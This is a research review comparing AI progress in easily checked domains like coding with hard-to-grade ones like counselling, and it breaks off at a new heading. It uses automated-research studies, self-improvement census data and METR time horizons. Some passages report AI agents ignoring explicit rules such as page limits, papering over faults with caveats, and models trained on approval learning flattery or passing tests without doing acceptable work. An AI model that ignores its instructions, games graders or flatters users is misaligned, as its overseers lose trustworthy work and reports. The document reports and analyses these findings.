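Kirgis and colleagues, a team from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested agents that could run experiments but had no score to improve. They took two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days, with thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the originals were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or in their training data. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

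The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also ignored explicit rules, including the paper's length limit.

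The agents had received automatic AI reviews that identified many of the faults the experts later raised, but they added caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments. So they failed partly to act on criticism, as well as to recognise bad work. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become too attached to their first approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own methods. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI progress will become explosive. The agents' software, and not just the models, may partly explain the agents' failures, and newer models could do better. Ignoring a page limit, for instance, seems easier to fix than abandoning a good idea too soon.

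| | What the AI had to do | Feedback while working | Standard of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments for a given task | Experimental results | Progress for the computing power used | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts |
| Ten-failures study | Reduce a known failure | Measurements of the failure | The same measurements | Best methods beat those of 28 researchers |
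| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer a broad question and write a paper | Experimental results and AI reviews | Opinion of the original authors | Both papers rejected |
| TASTE | Choose the better of two proposals | None | Experts' preferences | 60% for the best model, about 77% for people |

The agents in the Princeton study could also run experiments, so feedback alone doesn't explain the pattern in the table. They did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and whether to give up after a disappointing result. The four studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with what OpenAI's staff said about judgement.

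### Which research problems AI now handles well

Automated researchers are now good at problems where the goal is stated, each attempt produces a measurable result, and failed attempts waste few resources. Examples include watching a training run for faults, repairing a broken experiment, and finding a training method that lowers a measured failure. TasteVal adds choosing experiments, which extends the list well beyond coding. The work on serving code shows that automated researchers can still fail at a measurable goal when the system is large or the agent has to finish alone.

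Agents are much less reliable at deciding which questions are worth pursuing, or when to persist with an idea after poor early results. People still do most of this at both companies. That would explain how Anthropic's progress could double while agents fail at open-ended research, since a few people can set goals for many agents. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that improving measurable results could by itself make AI progress explosive. METR's assessment suggests that it can at least speed up progress considerably on the tasks the index covers.

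The same division would apply within a single project to build a counselling grader. An automated researcher could probably do well at raising the correlation between a model judge and clinicians above the 0.56 in *TherapyGym*, because every attempt would produce a number. People still have to decide questions such as whether the clinicians' scale is the right thing to predict.

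## Would automated AI research widen the gap between domains or narrow it?

Faster AI research could improve a product in four ways: better graders, general gains in efficiency and pretraining, more practice tasks for checkable domains, and data from real use. These affect the gap between coding and counselling differently.

General improvements in AI models help every domain, because applications such as coding assistants and chatbots start from the same better model. Researchers measure these improvements as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3-fold a year for pretraining and 3.5- to 10-fold a year for training as a whole. But automating research may speed up these general improvements less than it first seems. Cunningham and colleagues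 expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test.

More practice tasks widen the gap between programming and counselling. An AI agent can plant bugs in a thousand programs, write tests that detect them, and run the code to confirm that the tests work. Nobody can mass-produce counselling sessions with known results in this way. AI-built graders and simulated clients narrow the gap by giving a counselling chatbot something to practise against. So far, they have mainly improved therapists' ratings of the chatbot's technique.

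Faster research doesn't make data from real use arrive sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that nobody can arbitrarily speed up physical work such as making better chips, and the same is true of a client's recovery. Wider use produces more outcomes at once, but each one still takes just as long.

### An illustration

Amdahl's law also applies to a single domain. If automation speeds up a share *p* of the work of improving that domain by a factor of *k*, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). The shares in this table are invented.

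| | Coding | Counselling | Counselling with good graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model improvement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Practice tasks and automatic grading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total share sped up (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Waiting for people and results | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Speed-up if *k* = 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Speed-up if *k* = 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Speed-up if *k* = 100 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

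The result depends mostly on *p*. Making the automated work a hundred times faster instead of ten times raises counselling's speedup only from 1.6 to 1.7, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Good graders would raise it to 2.7 by increasing *p*. If both domains had the same *p*, they would speed up equally whatever *k* was. Nobody has measured *p* for either domain, so any forecast that the gap will widen relies on guesses about these shares.

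Even with good graders, coding speeds up about twice as much as counselling. Graders make the gap smaller than it would be without them, but automation speeds up counselling more than coding only if counselling has the higher *p*.

Whether the gap widens also depends on how one measures it. Suppose that at the old pace the coding assistant would reach some standard in 12 months and the counselling chatbot in 36. With *k* = 10 and no good graders, they take about 2 and 23 months, so the wait between them shrinks from 24 months to 21. With good graders, it shrinks to 11. But after one year of automated research without good graders, coding has made as much progress as it would have in 5.3 years at the old pace, and counselling only as much as in 1.6 years. The coding assistant is then further ahead of the chatbot than it would have been at the old pace.

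The formula leaves out the possibility that better researchers need fewer slow steps. If well-designed trials halved the waiting in counselling, from 0.6 to 0.3 of the original work, its speed-up would be 1 / (0.3 + 0.04), or 2.9. That is more than increasing *k* alone could give.

Cunningham and colleagues show how the gap could keep widening while AI research accelerates. Better models speed up research only through the "narrow" abilities that research needs. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further efficiency gains arrive 1.2% faster. Progress then accelerates, because the figure is above 1%. Growth in "broad" abilities also depends on how much each efficiency gain improves them. If that effect weakens by 0.3% for every 1% rise in efficiency, the total for broad abilities is 0.9%, which is below the threshold, so their growth slows down while research speeds up. Cunningham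 and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data might weaken the effect. They also cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, in which case data may not become a bottleneck.

### Where researchers have built self-improvement loops

We can estimate indirectly which domains have a high *p* by looking at where AI systems already improve themselves. In a self-improvement loop, a system examines the results of its attempts, changes its training data, its parameters or the software around the model, and starts the next round from the changed version. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 such loops in 22 domains, across 45 systems that appeared between 2022 and August 2026.

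Each domain is placed on a five-rung ladder according to how its practical benchmark checks results. Law is on rung 5, even though it has plenty of multiple-choice exams, because experts judge the quality of practical legal work. The last column averages model scores over the 17 domains that have a suitable score.

| Rung | How results are checked | Domains | Loops | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
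| 1 | Running tests, or matching a known answer | 9, including software and olympiad mathematics | 41 | 92% |
| 2 | Simulation | Engineering design, interactive environments such as games | 10 | 55% |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | Machine-learning replication, single-cell genomics | 2 | 59% |
| 4 | Carrying out a procedure with an instrument | Robotic manipulation, laboratory biology, materials science | 1 | 33% |
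| 5 | Expert judgement with no known right answer | Law, history, health, philosophy, economics, classical languages | 1 | 72% |

Rungs 1 to 3 contain 53 of the 55 loops. The rank correlation between a domain's rung and its number of loops is −0.75, where −1 would mean that the number of loops fell with every step up in difficulty of checking. Counselling is not among the 22 domains, but by the same rule it would probably belong on rung 5.

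The number of loops rises with model scores, with a correlation of 0.64, so a simpler explanation would be that people build loops where models are already good. But when Tan and colleagues compared domains with similar scores, the correlation between loops and rung was still −0.67. When they compared domains on similar rungs, the correlation between loops and scores fell to 0.45, which is not statistically significant. They conclude that checking, not capability, determines where self-improvement is possible. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 17 domains, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with capability mattering a good deal.

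The scores also have two problems, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. Four of the five scores on rung 5 come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while many on rung 1 come from 2026 models. Newer scores would probably show models doing very well on history or economics exams even though those domains have no loops, which would strengthen the case for checking. But these are exam scores, and models do much worse at practical work. In the six domains where Tan and colleagues compared the two, practical scores were 35 to 83 points lower, though most of those comparisons mix different models. If models are still poor at the work historians do, a lack of capability may explain the missing loops after all.

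### How far to trust the pattern

Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs themselves, in a paper arguing that checking is what matters. But they give a reason for every assignment, and the correlation doesn't depend on just one or two assignments. For instance, moving both health and economics from rung 5 to rung 2 weakens it only to −0.66.

A rung describes a domain, and the grader in a particular loop can differ from what is typical of that domain. The one loop in law predicts which criminal charge fits a case, a narrow task with an answer key, and one of the software loops used a rubric. Counting the systems by the grader each one used gives a similar picture. Of the 45 systems, 31 relied on tests, answer keys or a computed score, 10 on rewards from a game or simulator, and only four on a model's or an expert's judgement.

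Ease of publication is a more serious problem. The census included only systems with a reported numerical result on a named benchmark, and benchmarks are more common where results are easy to check. Tan and colleagues also left out techniques used only in training, so the *TherapyGym* experiment would probably not have qualified.

A second count, in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), does not have the benchmark requirement. A search of preprints up to October 2026 for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants found 90 studies that described their own system this way and tested it, including studies whose loops failed. Of these, 65 (72%) were in domains with checkable results and 25 were in open-ended or mixed domains. An AI assistant did most of the classification, but it agreed closely with a human coder about the domain on a random sample. The work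 is therefore concentrated in checkable domains, but soft-feedback work is much less rare than two loops in 55 would suggest. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a "mixed" study may have some checkable results.

Neither count covers what AI companies do in private. Companies can pay doctors and lawyers to grade answers, they have data from users, and they don't have to publish anything. Meta trained its assistant on users' heart reactions, and Moonshot says it trains on hundreds of domains. So published loops probably understate, by an unknown amount, how much work goes into soft-feedback domains. But the measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the research that AI does by itself is mostly checkable.

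A zero in the census may also mean that nobody tried to build a loop. Tan and colleagues attribute the pattern to cost, since researchers build loops where checking is cheap. Automated researchers would make it much cheaper to write the software for a loop in history or counselling, but they would not make a historian's time cheaper or a client's recovery quicker. The pattern should therefore weaken where programmers were scarce and persist where experts or outcomes were. It shows little sign of weakening so far. All 33 loops that Tan and colleagues added to their census in August 2026 were on rungs 1 and 2.

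### The argument over Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025), Steve Newman challenged the *AI 2027* scenario's forecast that automation would soon make AI research hundreds of times faster. In the scenario, research runs 5 times as fast once AI can do all the coding, 25 times as fast once AI surpasses the best human researchers, and 250 times as fast once AI is vastly better than they are.

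Newman argues that AI research involves far more than running experiments. It includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and checking a model's tone, and each application domain may need its own way of generating training data and judging answers, probably with help from experts. Some of these activities will be automated later than others. If judging answers to "fuzzy" tasks is one of the later ones, no amount of progress elsewhere will quickly improve models at those tasks.

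In the comments, Newman gave an example in which research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and little or no help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can run at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that the scenario's milestones exclude this case by definition. An AI that surpasses the best human researchers must be at least competitive with them at whatever would otherwise hold research up. It also runs faster than they do. If AI only matched people at Newman's ten activities but did them 30 times as fast, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that the objection came largely from misunderstanding the milestones.

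This left the question partly open, because the difficulty moved to an earlier stage. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, including judgements that are hard to check, then a company has to produce that ability before it can benefit from the researcher's speed. Part of the gap between domains would have to close before the fastest progress began. But AI research may depend less on such judgements. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* acknowledges that automation may not depend on the open-ended skills it tests. In that case, research could accelerate early while counselling lagged behind.

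Newman also asked whether an AI researcher would have to be superb at creative writing to improve models at it. Greenblatt thought not, because human researchers improve models at things they can't do well themselves, an automated researcher could quickly learn what it needed about a field, and the internet already has enough writing to train a superhuman author. This is a good reply for fiction but a weaker one for counselling, because few records of whole treatments are public.

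Greenblatt made a partial exception for expertise in getting data from people, but expected that AI companies would not need it in the end. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that data collection should probably be treated separately from the speed-up in research. So the figure of 250 does not imply that real-world data will come 250 times faster. Similarly, Greenblatt's general rule that AI working at ten times the speed does ten years of human work in one year applies only if the work "doesn't have any environmental bottleneck", which excludes work that has to wait twelve weeks for clients' results.

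The scenario estimates that the last step, from a vastly superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, would take 95 years of work at human speed, or less than five months at 250 times that speed. It attributes roughly a third of the step to extending the AI's abilities from AI research to everything else, which would include the conversational part of counselling. When a commenter called this step under-argued, one author conceded that the justification was not thorough. The author gave two reasons for the step: the ability to manage long, varied projects carries over to other fields, and an AI that learns from very little data can quickly pick up any field's knowledge. Both are plausible, but neither explains where the first reliable data on a new counselling method would come from.

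Greenblatt thought that computing power was a more serious limit than tasks that resist automation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. A year later Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR, judged that the evidence for a bottleneck in computing power, data or anything else was not overwhelming. A shortage of computing power would slow every domain, but it would also force companies to choose which domains to work on.

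### Neglect or difficulty

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka (2025) says he thinks this choice explains much of the present gap. His premise is that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, because success there speeds up everything else. They value other work mainly as a way to raise or earn money. The industry is also small and can pursue only a few priorities, which is why coding agents were almost the only competent agents in 2025.

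AI companies constantly work on AI research, so slow progress there reflects real difficulty, while slow progress in teaching may only mean that nobody has seriously tried. Paleka therefore expects AI research to become automated fairly steadily. In other fields, such as teaching and fiction writing, public models would perform well below their potential for a year or two, until companies turned to those fields and performance improved abruptly.

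Paleka agrees with the checkable-domains camp about which work changes first, but not about why or for how long. In the counselling illustration, they disagree about what the slow 60% consists of. If most of it is work that companies have neglected, *p* jumps when they turn to it, and the chatbot improves quickly. If most of it is waiting for clients, even infinitely fast research makes progress only 1.7 times faster, and no abrupt change follows.

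There is evidence for both. In *TherapyGym*, 280 updates improved a small model's counselling technique from very poor to moderate, which suggests that some of the lag was due to neglect. But OpenAI and Meta trained on users' approval, in products used by enormous numbers of people, and got flattery and "Bye! Sending Love!" Those failures came from a poor training signal rather than neglect. Paleka's explanation probably fits fiction better than counselling, because a reader can judge a short story in minutes, and companies could collect many such judgements if they wanted to.

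Paleka thinks the abilities that pretraining has not already supplied are more specialised and less related to each other, so companies will have to work on many of them deliberately. The other fields are therefore more likely to catch up in several separate jumps than all at once.

### Could automated researchers solve grading?

The strongest reason to expect the gap to narrow is that grading is itself a research problem. An AI researcher able to speed up its own field many times over could presumably also study what makes counselling work, design a grader and use it to train the chatbot. If so, the difficulty of checking is temporary, and the census shows only where loops were easy to build before such researchers existed.

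The argument has a weak step. Designing a plausible grader is easier than finding out whether it is right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as a formula. Suppose the grader used in training has a bias, *b*, such as a preference for long answers, and a second grader measures the final result. If the second grader shares a fraction λ of the bias, it will on average overstate the true improvement by

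λ × (*b* after training − *b* before training)

If training earns the chatbot 10 undeserved points from the first grader, and λ is 0.6, then 6 points of the measured improvement are false. Choosing a second grader from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ. In one study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers even though they were no more accurate, and judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

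One can estimate λ only by comparison with something that doesn't share the bias, such as a test or a panel of experts. Such checks are available for coding but mostly not for counselling. Of the 25 open-ended or mixed studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's count, only one relied on people alone to grade the final result, and five had no evaluation beyond the tasks used for development. So the scores could show the gap narrowing when it isn't, particularly if the same few models build the chatbots, the simulated clients and the graders.

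Current research agents give little reason for optimism on this point. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in computing. Only one had shown that it could check its findings against an outside source of truth as part of its own loop, and it was an older system that took physical measurements and was not built on a language model. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the same field, finds high autonomy more credible where results are quick to verify than where validation is slow or depends on ethical limits and institutions. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) adds that automated research now works best where people have already settled how to measure success. These findings are about present systems, whereas the optimists have much better ones in mind.

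More capable researchers would still need outside evidence, but they may need much less of it. If clients' twelve-week results are used only to correct a grader, and four rounds of correction are enough, the waiting comes to 48 weeks and counselling could follow coding by a year or two. Forty rounds would mean waiting more than nine years, so the number of rounds matters more than the speed of the researcher. Fewer rounds might be needed if an AI could learn enough from the trials that psychologists have already published.

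Automating AI research would probably widen the gap between domains at first. Automated researchers can start producing coding tasks immediately, whereas a new counselling grader needs at least one round of real results before anyone has good reason to trust it. Nobody knows how long that delay would be, and it could differ a great deal between domains. Whether the gap later narrows depends on how well the graders predict real results.

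## In what order have benchmarks been solved?

Benchmark scores record which skills AI systems have already mastered and when, so they offer a test of the idea that checkable domains lead. They are easy to misread, because scores on most benchmarks follow an S-curve and not a straight line. A simple version is:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(*g* − *d*)))

Here *g* is the model's capability and *d* is the difficulty of the benchmark. Suppose capability rises by one unit every quarter. The score then goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who saw only the step from 2% to 5% and extended it in a straight line would expect 95% to be about 30 quarters away, when it is six. Another who saw only the step from 27% to 50% might conclude that AI progress had accelerated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that a benchmark can distinguish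 between models only in the middle of this curve, which models pass through quickly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that scores may show only which model is better, and not by how much.

When models solve a benchmark also depends on *d*, which its designers choose. They usually look for tasks that current models fail, and how far beyond those models' abilities they aim depends partly on their budget. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recalls that many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about a hundred thousand dollars. So models may solve a mathematics benchmark before a legal one because the legal one was harder to begin with.

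### The scores so far

The table compares tests with different kinds of grading. The GPQA scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 of interactive games without instructions. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported the first score on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize, which runs both tests, published the other ARC scores. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. The forecasting figures come from the prediction site Metaculus, where Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals.

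| Test | What decides the score | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice answers | 35%, July 2023 | 87%, July 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Exact answers | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Progress in a game | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software tests | – | 70–75%, August 2025 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a maintainer would accept the change | Launched October 2026 | 49.1%, November 2026 |
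| Open mathematics problems | Proofs, many of them computer-checked | – | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000, October 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasts | Real events | Professionals ahead by 20 points a question, spring 2025 | Ahead by 0.26, a statistical tie, summer 2026 |
| GDPval (samples of professional work) | Experts' comparisons | – | Parity with experts, December 2025 |
| *TherapyGym* (counselling technique) | Therapists' rubric | 0.15 out of 1 for a small model | 0.57 after training, 2026 |

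GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is for the standard setup. The model scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The mathematics figure comes from an unreleased OpenAI model and is for problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, so it represents a much higher level of skill than 87% on GPQA does. The *TherapyGym* row is for one small model, not the best available AI.

Scores on tests with exact answers rose very quickly, but two rows don't fit a simple rule that checkable skills come first. GDPval is graded on experts' opinions, and models reached parity within months of its launch. Forecasting has slow feedback, since a question about an election can't be scored until the election, yet the bots nearly caught up in about a year. The delay is much less of an obstacle because developers can train on thousands of settled questions, as long as the model hasn't already read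 about the outcomes. No comparable archive is available for whole courses of counselling.

### Time horizons

METR uses a different scale, which has no fixed ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR paid skilled people to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the average time of those who succeeded. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

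probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate, *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 40 hours and β is 0.7, that is only about 5.5 hours. So a model that can do a week's work half the time may be reliable only on tasks that take less than a day.

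A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. A model doesn't have an even chance of success on every task whose length matches its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

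Horizons have grown very fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025, and by January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. That month, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

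These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version then in use, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful of lucky successes can change the result a lot, as *How to game the METR plot* describes.

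METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

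Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fast doubling time in the first range would not have been good evidence of the doubling time in the second.

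### Other domains and the November 2026 update

METR compared horizons across domains in 2025. It found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two domains have the same doubling time, the wait between them is

wait = log₂(ratio of their horizons) × doubling time

A domain with a hundredth of coding's time horizon is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach coding's present level in nearly four years at the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, or in two years if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months.

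METR's calculation works only for domains where human time is a good measure of difficulty and someone can say whether an attempt succeeded. Counselling doesn't meet the first condition, because a session usually lasts about fifty minutes whether the client has mild exam nerves or has just lost a child. METR's result is good evidence that rapid progress extends beyond software, but it can't show whether AI is improving at a similar rate in counselling.

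The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January version showed a similar pace, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies became unable to keep increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning. The update shows no such slowdown yet.

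*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research, including judgement, where results were weaker. In one task, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own work, and staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

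Accounts of the evaluation-design task seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design could pass METR's bar and still need too much work to be worth using. Either way, models improved in a year at a task that only people could grade. There are few such tasks, and a change between two verbal grades can't be converted into a doubling time, so nobody can say whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or started further behind.

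### The same subject with different graders

Coding and counselling differ in subject, difficulty and grading, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of grading alone. A better test would change only the grading. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, came close to this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The original programmers had written tests for each task, which the model could not see, and it passed them on 38% of attempts.

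METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand to judge whether a maintainer could accept them as they were. None were acceptable, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmer spent on the whole task.

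Four attempts are too few to establish a rate. If half of all passing attempts were acceptable, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the four were, and if a quarter were, the chance would be 32%. These projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic agent. But the result would be unlikely if passing the tests were nearly the same as doing the job.

Subjective grading may not explain the failures. The reviewers had a higher standard, because they wanted working code, tests, documentation, correct formatting and good style together. Documentation and style are harder to score than formatting, which a program can check and a developer could easily add to the reward. Some of the gap therefore came from things developers hadn't checked, and would close quickly once they did. METR raised a similar possibility, noting that agents made decent progress on the goals that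 are harder to score and might be improving at them just as fast from a lower starting point.

The newer FrontierCode 2.0 grades changes by much the same standard as METR's reviewers. Its tasks are different, but Claude Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% suggests that models have become much better at writing acceptable code since August 2025. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the older SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

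OpenAI's FrontierScience makes a similar comparison in science. It includes olympiad questions with short answers and research questions that need a rubric to grade. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions. The research questions are also harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of grading from the effect of difficulty. The gap of 52 percentage points could still represent a short delay. On the invented S-curve at the start of this section, a score takes about 2.3 quarters to rise from 25% to 77%, so if both sets followed that curve, progress on the research questions would be only about seven months behind.

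### Very large software tasks

The longest tasks that AI has completed are software projects whose results are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in spring 2026 that such tasks had changed his forecasts. He estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. He tentatively put the horizon itself at between a month and several years.

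Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps a model both in training and in use. The agent writes a large set of tests, then spends days finding ones its program fails and fixing the faults. It makes many mistakes, but the tests expose them, so few cause it to fail the task. Once an agent can notice and correct most of its own errors, a task twice as long need not be much harder.

Greenblatt had agents work largely on their own on three projects. On two software projects, they completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work after an hour or two of human guidance, although the code was poor and had bugs. On the third, improving an AI system that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt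 thought this kind of judgement was improving considerably more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks.

One reply to Greenblatt was that these projects are long but easy to divide. Hundreds of programmers who knew little about the whole project could each fix one failing test, so the relevant time horizon might be a few days. Greenblatt thought that reasonably likely. If the reply is right, the results are little evidence of how well AI would do long work that is hard to divide, such as a course of counselling, where a client who met a new counsellor every week would have to start again each time.

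A researcher later tested whether ease of checking affected performance on METR's own tasks and found almost no effect. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could easily check its score, and the researcher compared these ratings with how much better or worse four models did than their time horizons predicted. Hardly any property made a clear difference. This is weak evidence against Greenblatt, because nearly all of METR's tasks are automatically graded software tasks, and the researcher still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others. But it suggests that "easy to check" is too crude to predict which of two software tasks a model will manage.

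### Time horizons and companies' own records

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on Epoch AI's index, then compared them with internal data on how the models did on work that each company's staff had given them. At 80% success, the METR-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Naam found that the gap was growing, and Faisal reports that it had roughly tripled since June.

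A constant gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, because a ratio of 33 is about five doublings and that is how long they take at METR's latest rate. A growing gap would be more serious, because practical ability would be improving more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

METR had warned about part of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and its human times come from people new to the problem. Staff at OpenAI already know their own code, so a job that takes them 20 minutes might take a newcomer two hours. METR says in its explanation of time horizons that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work. On this reading, Naam's evidence counts more against how people use the chart than against the chart itself.

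The choice of 80% success also matters. In October, OpenAI's own success rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives, roughly, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The March rates give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 80% horizon therefore hardly moved in seven months, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. Two points can't be used to test whether the curve is the right one, because it always fits them exactly, and staff may have changed which tasks they delegated. Still, the calculation suggests that the models were quickly learning to complete longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

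Naam's critics also objected that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the agent lacks a password or the request rests on a mistake. Such tasks most affect the horizons measured at high success rates. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same calculation would put the 80% horizon for the rest at about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were, it would be about 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two to five, which is a good part of the 33-fold gap but well short of all of it.

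OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. The dispute over Naam's finding is therefore mostly about its size rather than its direction. Greenblatt had estimated in March that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

### Which skills get a benchmark

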